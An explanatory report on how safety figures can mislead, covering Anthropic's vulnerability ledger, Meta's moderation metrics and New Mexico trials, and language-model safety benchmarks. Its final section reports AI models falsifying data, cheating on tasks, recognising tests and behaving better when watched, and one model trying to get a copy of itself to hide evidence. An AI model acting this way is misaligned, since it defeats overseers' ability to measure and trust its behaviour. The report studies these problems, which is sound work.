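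A rising count of fixes doesn't show whether a program is getting safer, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Suppose a program starts the year with 1,000 flaws, and its developers find 300 and fix 200. If they also introduce 100 new flaws, the program ends the year with 900 and is probably safer. If they write much more code and introduce 400, it ends with 1,200. The company could accurately report 300 flaws found and 200 fixed in both cases.

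Flaws also differ in importance. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritize flaws by whether attackers are exploiting them, how exposed the affected systems are and how much the business depends on those systems. A team that followed this advice might fix fewer flaws than one that started with the easiest, and still leave its company safer.

### Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws

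Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software, and gave selected partners access to its Mythos model. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Anthropic also uses its Claude models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It reports flaws to the software's maintainers and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows how much the numbers differ between stages. All but the last row are Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026.

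| Stage | Number | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 | Whether they are real |
| Confirmed by outside security firms | 6,009 of the 6,376 checked | Whether the maintainers know about them |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Whether the maintainers will fix them; 3,225 went without an independent check |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 | Whether users have installed the fix |
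| Exploited | 2 of 442 flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic | How much damage the attacks did |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by its researcher Patrick Garrity, criticizes how few of Glasswing's findings have been fixed. Garrity used the ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Without duplicates and findings Anthropic has withdrawn, 5,276 remain. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic has reported 4,866 of these to maintainers and has not yet reported 193, and the ledger marks the other 217 as fixed. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure".

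This comparison is unfair, because the larger number includes every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it. The number of fixes is also in dispute. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a fix, including the 217. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings, while the 629 are 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers, which is still low but reflects a backlog more than a failure.

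The trend can also look good or bad, depending on which figure is quoted. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted figures to a security mailing list showing that by May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes. Since then, the share known to be fixed has doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix has tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

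Garrity seems to have misread the ledger's count of duplicates, which rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. He takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates show that Anthropic had been counting some flaws more than once, which is a different problem. It has since removed them from its totals, which is why some of the November figures were lower than October's.

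Garrity is right to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. The figure applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, or 17% of the total, and the firms concentrate on those that seem most serious. It also includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reviewed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed assessment. One project isn't enough to establish the overall rate, but every false report takes up a maintainer's time, and none of the dashboard's totals include that time.

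Anthropic is fairly open about these limits. It writes that the number of confirmed flaws "should only be taken as one proxy for impact", and that the number of fixes is more reliable but lags behind. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says that its capacity to check findings by hand is the bottleneck. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but only to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The ledger contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the details.

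The ledger also leaves out part of what the programme has achieved. Cornelißen notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without those flaws appearing in it. Garrity argues that the warnings at the project's launch were exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic. He may be right, but attackers would also exploit few flaws if defenders were finding and fixing them first.

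Both commentators have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data about flaws and Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small AI-assisted search for them. KIberschutz checks every finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That rate is far higher than Anthropic's, and the approach is much easier on maintainers, but it has produced only 96 fixes, against Anthropic's 629. A programme that aimed for the highest possible fix rate would report only flaws that maintainers were almost certain to fix, and would leave many others for attackers to find.

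The speed of fixes may soon matter more than the number of flaws found or fixed. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time between reporting a flaw and publishing its details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The shorter deadline should encourage faster fixes, but if maintainers can't keep up, attackers may read about a flaw before a fix exists. The share of flaws that maintainers fix before the deadline would therefore be a more useful figure than either total.

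## Facebook and Instagram's figures for harmful content

Meta can count the harmful posts it finds on Facebook and Instagram but not the ones it misses, just as a software company can't count undiscovered flaws. Meta says it must protect its users' "safety, privacy, dignity and authenticity". Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, now published twice a year, gives several figures for how well it enforces its rules. The two most disputed are the proactive rate and prevalence.

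### The proactive rate

The proactive rate is the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. Software detects most of the content found this way.

Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40. Its software found 39, and a user reported the other. The proactive rate is 39 ÷ 40, or 97.5%, but the company has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. The rate does not count the 960 posts that stay up, so it would still be 97.5% if there were 960,000 of them.

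The rate can also rise while the company removes no more than before. If it had removed 40 of 1,000 posts a few years earlier, and its software had found only 10 of them, the rate would have been 25%. The rise from 25% to 97.5% would spare users the work of reporting, but 960 posts would stay up in both years.

In *Proactive rate*, a page that explains the figure, Meta acknowledges that the rate doesn't reflect the violations it missed, or how many people saw a post before the software found it. A post that a million people view before Meta removes it therefore counts as a success if nobody reported it. Meta adds that a wave of identical spam can raise the rate and that better reporting tools can lower it. Yet it also calls the rate "an indicator of how effectively we detect violations", which is hard to reconcile with leaving out every violation it failed to detect.

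The proactive rate also depends on how Meta counts user reports. Until 2023, when a user reported a post, Meta treated the comments under it as reported too. It then began counting a comment as reported only if someone had reported that comment, and the proactive rate rose for several types of violation, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. The new rule is arguably more accurate, but the rise did not come from better software.

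### Prevalence

Prevalence is the estimated share of all content views that are of content that breaks the rules. A prevalence of 0.05% means that 5 of every 10,000 views were of such content. Meta, then called Facebook, said it wanted a measure that also included posts nobody had detected or reported, because these can account for more views of violating content than posts that are removed slowly (Facebook, 2019).

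This makes prevalence much closer to an outcome measure. One hateful post with a million views counts for more than a thousand hateful posts that nobody reads. The company can also lower prevalence by showing doubtful posts to fewer people, without deleting them.

### The dispute over hate speech

In November 2020 Facebook announced that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, and called this measure, prevalence, its "North Star". Fortune (2020) reports that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, calculated that people could be viewing hate speech as many as 10 billion times a week. The ADL also objected that Facebook's algorithms might show more hate speech to users who were already looking for it. Facebook replied that its figure described overall levels and gave little information about the average user. That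 is true, so a low figure can't reassure the people who see the most hate speech.

A larger dispute followed in October 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published an article on Facebook's use of AI against harmful posts. According to a summary by the news service OODA Loop, the posts that the AI removed accounted for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was then over 97%, up from 23.6% when it first published the figure. Both numbers could be right, for the same reason as in the invented example, although the lower estimate was based on views rather than posts.

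Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, replied within days in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). He said the estimate came from leaked documents and argued that removals were the wrong thing to count. When the software is unsure about a post, Facebook may show it to fewer people or stop recommending the group it came from. Deleting every doubtful post would also remove posts by people describing hate speech they have suffered. Rosen accepted that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and said the company had consistently called prevalence its most important measure. Prevalence had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters, to 0.05%.

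This is a good defence of prevalence. If total viewing stayed at the level the ADL had assumed, the fall in prevalence meant about five billion fewer views of hate speech a week, and Rosen credited improved AI with a significant part of the fall. But he offered no other estimate of the share of hate speech that Facebook removed. A reader who sees "97%" in an enforcement report will probably take it for that share, whatever the company says elsewhere about prevalence.

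An outside advisory group found the metrics reasonable, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), but wanted the company to be more open about how it detects harmful content and to give users more ways to influence its policies. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY later examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them "fairly stated, in all material respects" under the specified criteria. An audit like this confirms that the figures are right but doesn't show whether users are safe.

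### Prevalence in 2026

Meta's latest figures show that events outside its control can change prevalence. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta attributes both rises to real-world events. It describes each as a rise of 0.05%, but this is in percentage points, so people's exposure rose by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram. Over the same period, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell by more than a quarter, which Meta credits to its use of large language models.

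Meta now also publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of posts it acted against that had broken a rule. The figure was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. This measure is useful alongside prevalence because a company could otherwise lower prevalence by deleting many posts that broke no rule.

Meta will use AI to help measure prevalence starting with its next reports, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. This could let it check far more views. However, if this AI misses the same harmful content as the AI that removes posts, the reported prevalence will be too low. Human reviewers would need to keep checking a random sample to detect this.

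### What young teenagers reported

From 2009 to 2015, Arturo Béjar ran the engineering team responsible for protecting Facebook's users, and he returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In November 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee about a 2021 internal survey that asked Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in those seven days.

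That is 260 times the 0.05% that Facebook published for hate speech in the same year. The two figures concern different harms, but the gap is mostly due to Facebook's figure being a share of views and the other a share of people. If 10,000 teenagers each view 1,000 posts a week, there are 10 million views in total. At a prevalence of 0.05%, 5,000 of those views are of content that breaks the rules, or one for every two teenagers. If those 5,000 views were spread at random, about 39% of the teenagers would see at least one such post in a week.

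Suppose that 1,300 of the teenagers, or 13%, also receive a sexual message from a stranger. Prevalence remains 0.05%, because it does not cover private messages. Even if the company counted each of those messages as a violating view, prevalence would rise only to 0.063%. Some advances would still not count, because they break no written rule. For example, a man who keeps telling a 14-year-old how grown-up she looks may be careful to write nothing that a reviewer would remove.

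The survey also has weaknesses. Teenagers decided for themselves what counted as an unwanted advance, and some of the advances may have come from classmates. People who had bad experiences that week may have been more willing to answer, and some may have remembered an older incident as a recent one. But even if the true figure were half as high, about one young teenager in 15 would still have received an unwanted sexual advance in a single week.

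An average across all users can also hide a difference between age groups, so a parent learns little from it about what a 13-year-old will encounter. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes an internal Meta presentation from 2023, which stated that "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults". Meta uses "integrity" to refer to work against harmful content and behaviour.

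Other harms involve no forbidden content. The court also cited a 2022 presentation which reported that 18.3% of the teenagers on Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A girl who scrolls through harmless dance videos until three in the morning slightly lowers prevalence, because she adds hundreds of views to the total and none of them are of violating content.

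### The New Mexico child-safety trial

In December 2023 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. The state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and about harm to children's mental health. Torrez's investigators had opened Facebook and Instagram accounts while posing as users younger than 14, and Carrier Management (2026) reports that these accounts received sexually explicit material. States have also used consumer-protection laws against chatbot makers.

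The jury had to decide whether specific statements about safety had misled users. The statements came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive; Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram; and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety. In *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, Lee (2026) reports that jurors also worked through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose. These included its problems enforcing the ban on users under 13, the prevalence of content about teenage suicide, and its algorithms' role in promoting sensational or harmful material.

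Meta's lawyers answered that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful content, and acknowledged that some gets through. They said Meta designs its apps to connect friends and family, not predators. Meta also invoked the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. It argued that the state could not separate the alleged harm from users' posts, because Meta's algorithms and design features serve to publish those posts.

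On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had made misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. It imposed $375 million in penalties. According to KSFR (2026), a Santa Fe radio station, this was the maximum of $5,000 for each of 37,500 young users, on each of two counts. The penalty was less than a fifth of what the state had sought, according to Newsday. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal.

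### Later rulings and a settlement

In a second phase of the case, without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay for screening, treatment and other help for young people, and to change how its platforms work for children in the state. A separate New Mexico lawsuit concerned older statements by Facebook about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The table lists the main outcomes of 2026.

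| Date | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Jury finds that Meta misled the public about child safety | $375 million |
| 6 August | Judge orders Meta to pay into a fund to reduce harm to young people | $567 million |
| August | Meta settles child-safety claims with other states, without New Mexico | $17 billion |
| 25 September | Second jury finds 26 of 29 statements wilfully deceptive | Left to the judge |
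| 21 October | Judge sets the penalty in the second case | $25 billion |

Meta has said it will appeal the August order. According to PBS, the order applies only to children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that Meta has also signalled it will appeal the $25 billion penalty.

In the second case, the jury found deceptive statements about hate speech and about whether Facebook enforced its rules equally, as well as about privacy. Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, does not say whether any of these statements cited the proactive rate, so the verdict can't be read as a ruling on that figure.

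The penalties are a poor guide to the harm in each case because they depend heavily on how the jurors counted. In the first trial, the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 would have stayed off the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. In the second, the jury assigned 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's whole population, to each of 11 statements in major news outlets and about 1.4 million to each of 15 others, for a total of nearly 44 million. The judge then cut the penalty from a possible $219 billion. Meta objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. The objection has some force, because a count of the whole population includes babies, who could not have read the statements.

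### The published figures in court

Béjar described the enforcement reports to the jury in the child-safety case in February. In August, Biedscheid ruled that they were "insufficient" to warn the public of the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misleading statements. He did not call the prevalence figures false in the judgment.

Part of the problem was that few people would see the reports. Meta's home page had no direct link to the section of its website containing them, and app users had to go through a menu, a help page and another button. But Biedscheid also relied on testimony about the reports' contents. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, said they assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems" and not how common those problems are. This is true of the proactive rate but less true of prevalence, which Facebook designed to include posts that nobody had detected. Lubin made a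 stronger point when he said teenagers could not learn from the reports how often users encounter suicide, eating disorders and sexual exploitation on the platforms.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to show every user under 18 in New Mexico a weekly banner with links to safety information, including the section with the enforcement reports. More teenagers may now find the reports, but a 14-year-old can't learn from them how many people of the same age received an unwanted sexual advance last week. A regular survey with results published by age group would provide that figure.

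The order also requires simple ways to report unwanted sexual advances and child sexual exploitation, and a person must review every exploitation report within 48 hours. If these reporting tools work, users will report more harmful content before the software finds it. Meta's proactive rate could then fall even as its platforms become safer for children.

The state had also asked for an independent child-safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because he considered the proposed standards "extremely vague and, often, aspirational", and said he wanted objective requirements instead. One of these requires Meta to report the rate at which it currently detects new images of child sexual abuse, and to improve that rate by at least 5% over a five-year period.

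The order does not define the rate of detection. If Meta's starting figure is 60%, it might need to reach 63% or 65%, depending on whether the 5% increase is relative or in percentage points. If Meta used something like the proactive rate and started at 97%, it could not meet the target, because either reading would require a rate above 100%. Calculating a true detection rate also requires estimating how many images Meta has missed.

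## Safety benchmarks for language models

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests, or of other questions and tasks, that developers use to score how safely an AI model behaves. Meta has to estimate how many harmful posts it misses, whereas a chatbot's developer can write the harmful requests itself and know exactly how many there are. That makes the count reliable, but only for those requests under the conditions of the test.

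### How a benchmark produces a score

To measure a refusal rate, a developer sends the model a list of harmful requests, and a grader, often another AI model, judges each reply. If the model declines 970 of 1,000 requests, its refusal rate is 97%. Anthropic and OpenAI now count any reply that gives no harmful help, including those that suggest a safer alternative.

Developers publish these scores in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model and describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, runs to more than 200 pages. Its main test of harmful requests covers 16 subject areas in seven languages.

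| Test | Model alone | Anthropic's consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got no harmful help | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child safety: single harmful requests that got no harmful help | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety: whole conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |

Both columns describe the same model, but in the consumer chatbot it also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation. These instructions cut the failure rate on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. A business that builds its own product on the model may write different instructions, so it can't assume that the 0.47% failure rate applies to its customers. Neither column includes the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in its released products.

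Scores also depend on how strict the grader is. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did almost two points worse than Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such replies as failures, even though many discouraged drug use. A charity that works with drug users might grade some of them as successes.

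The child-safety score falls from 99.90% on single messages to 84% on whole conversations, in which another AI model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful. Most of the drop must come from the user's persistence or the difficulty of the scenarios, rather than from the greater number of messages. A model that failed on 0.1% of messages would still get through ten of them without a failure 99% of the time. Anyone who saw only the single-message score would conclude that almost nothing was left to fix.

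### Scores close to 100%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 99.99% on tests of whether a user can override the model's higher-priority instructions. On OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection through outside material, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan ran a different test with 1,810 attacks and allowed 15 attempts in each scenario. At least one succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

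These results are more consistent than they look. An attack that works 0.6% of the time has about a 9% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts. An attacker who can plant the same text on thousands of web pages gets many more attempts than that, so the success rate for a single attempt is a poor measure of the danger.

OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning their scores were too close together to distinguish one model from another. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, not limited to safety. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without a margin of error, a reader can't tell whether a rise from 99.2% to 99.5% is a real improvement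 or due to chance.

Developers respond by writing harder tests. OpenAI now uses difficult conversations drawn from real use, built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. This way of choosing questions can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of requests, independently and at random. If the developer builds a test from the old model's failures, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally safe.

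OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It expected older models to do badly because the attacks were designed to defeat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacking AI model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. This is a good check on whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

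### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate, so developers add harmless questions on the same subjects as the harmful requests. For example, a test might pair a request for a way to poison a neighbour's dog with a question about which houseplants are poisonous to dogs, so that a model has to tell the two apart to do well on both.

One simple way to combine the results is to subtract the percentage of harmless requests a model refuses from the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything gets 100 − 100 = 0, and a model that refuses half of all requests at random gets 50 − 50 = 0. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones gets 95 − 2 = 93.

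Anthropic's harmless questions cover the same subjects and languages as its harmful ones. The system prompt that made Fable 5.1 safer also raised its refusals of harmless questions from 0% to 0.34%. Suppose that users send 2,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 20 of them harmful, and that the test scores hold for these requests. The system prompt would prevent about one harmful answer and cause about seven needless refusals. Preventing that answer is worth seven needless refusals if it would have helped someone build a weapon, but perhaps not if it would have helped someone pick a lock.

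A released product may refuse far more requests than the model did in testing. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier model, Fable 5, refused 0.01% of harmless requests without a system prompt. But when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that passed questions on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and evaluators running the Agents' Last Exam test reported that it refused about 35% of tasks.

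These tests contain many more technical questions than most people ask, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer refusals. But a biologist who relied on the figure of 0.01% would have been badly misled. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 cause fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 did at launch.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some benchmarks give a more capable model a better safety score even if its developer has done no extra safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. Their method had four steps:

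1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, which ranged from school maths to medical questions.
2. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. They combined each model's rescaled scores, z₁ to z₁₂, into one capability score, C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. They chose the weights w by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. It captured 70.8% of the variation across the tests.
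4. They ranked the models by C and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (the Spearman correlation).

A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model always got the better safety score, and −100% means that it always got the worse one. For comparison, American students' SAT and ACT maths scores have a correlation of 81.5%, and the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

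| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Confidence that matches accuracy, by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI (QuALITY, GPQA) | 88.8%, 77.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Resistance to older kinds of misleading text (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 78.7%, 62.1% |
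| Freedom from bias (Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs) | 33.2%, 28.5% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy, by calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three methods) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

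For the two rows on confidence, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on a single test instead of the capability score. Overall, around half of the benchmarks were strongly correlated with general ability, and most of these were about as strongly correlated with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. TruthfulQA's correlation with compute, for example, was 83.1%. A developer could therefore expect a better truthfulness score just from training a larger model.

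Such a gain can still be real, because a model that repeats fewer myths is better for its users, whatever the reason. It becomes safetywashing when the developer credits the gain to safety work or offers it as evidence that the model is less dangerous overall. As the last row of the table indicates, more capable models also contain more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. That danger is real, although the scoring nearly guarantees the correlation with capability by lowering a model's score for each question it answers correctly.

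The two ways of testing confidence show how a safety score can partly measure ability. Suppose one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always reports 90%. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weaker model gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the stronger one gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Lower is better, so the stronger model appears to know its limits better, although it is only more accurate. The calibration error compares confidence with average accuracy, and is zero for both.

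A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which type it is. The bias test BBQ has one set of ambiguous questions, which a biased model may answer with a stereotype, and a second set that gives enough information to answer correctly. Scores on the ambiguous set had a correlation of −37.3% with ability, and scores on the second set had a correlation of 76.8%. The second set was included only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has presented results on it as a measure of safety.

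Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with ability. They also conclude that theoretical arguments about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) are a counterproductive guide to research. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a shorter post about the study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) concede that a benchmark closely correlated with ability may fail to capture the safety property it was meant to test. In that case, the benchmark is at fault rather than the theorist's concern.

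### Objections to the correlation study

A reader of the post objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the two could correlate even if capability did nothing for safety. The correlations might then reflect the recent history of AI more than the benchmarks. For example, if developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlation in the table could become positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

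The author who posts as adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal connection and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models improve. The study also answers part of the objection. Ren and colleagues repeated their analysis on 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. TruthfulQA's correlation was still 69.7%, and sycophancy's was −65.6%, almost the same as for chat models. Safety training can't explain much of either result, because base models have had little or none.

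Another reader pointed out that a correlation does not measure how much a score changes. Suppose the least capable model scores 50% on a benchmark, the most capable scores 52%, and the rest fall between them in order of ability. The correlation is 100%, but greater ability has added only two points. adamk replied that a benchmark with such a small spread is less useful for safetywashing even if its correlation is high, because targeted safety work would probably raise the score much more than added ability would. He thought this was usually but not always true, and noted that scores can be close together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

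The models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so its coefficients may be out of date. The study noted that TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to ability among weaker models, and expected sycophancy to change in the same way. Recent system cards show that a more capable model can still score worse on harmful requests. Fable 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's ability tests, but without a system prompt it gave harmful help in 5.3% of cases, compared with 2.9% for Mythos 5.

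### Test requests and real misuse

*Intent Laundering* (2026) found that the harmful requests in safety test sets often don't resemble real misuse, so scores based on them can be too high. Developers have begun to write tests in which the harmful intent is less obvious. Anthropic's new test on covert influence campaigns has 16 scenarios, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. The harmful work often looks like an ordinary task, such as editing text or fixing code.

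Even a realistic request can mislead if the grader considers it alone. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help them attack software with known flaws. In ten sessions, they split the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow and never told the model what the pieces were for. Six sessions produced no working attack, and in the other four the testers got one only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, which would make the added danger small. But a benchmark that graded each request separately would have recorded no failures in any of the ten sessions.

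### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced some behavioural test results. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI was saying its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

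Researchers look for this awareness in the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In the Astra card, OpenAI says tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals", which are tests the model has already seen in training. The score may then show only how the model behaves when it believes it is being graded, but customers need to know how it behaves in ordinary use.

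The evaluator Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra before release, and it concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate more than 99% lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of 100. But in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

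Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, and true and false purposes moved the score in opposite directions. The gap between test and real behaviour was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

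An informal experiment with a newer Anthropic model fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The line told the model both that it was in a benchmark and roughly what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

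This problem makes good results in particular harder to trust. After assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, it could become more worried about catastrophic misbehaviour, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR had some reason for suspicion, since the incidents OpenAI had reported included a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. But if bad results and very good ones are both alarming, a test of behaviour can't reassure anyone on its own.

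Basing a test on real work can make it harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo, in a simulation, the final step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53%. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning had mentioned one, the reduction was still about 57%.

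Awareness that the models expressed therefore can't explain the improvement, but awareness they kept out of their reasoning still might. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than its predecessor over what appears in its chain of thought. The simulation was also slightly unrealistic. When an AI judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

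Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. If developers published this gap beside each safety score, customers could judge how much of the measured safety to expect from the product they buy.

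## OpenAI's scores for conversations with users in distress

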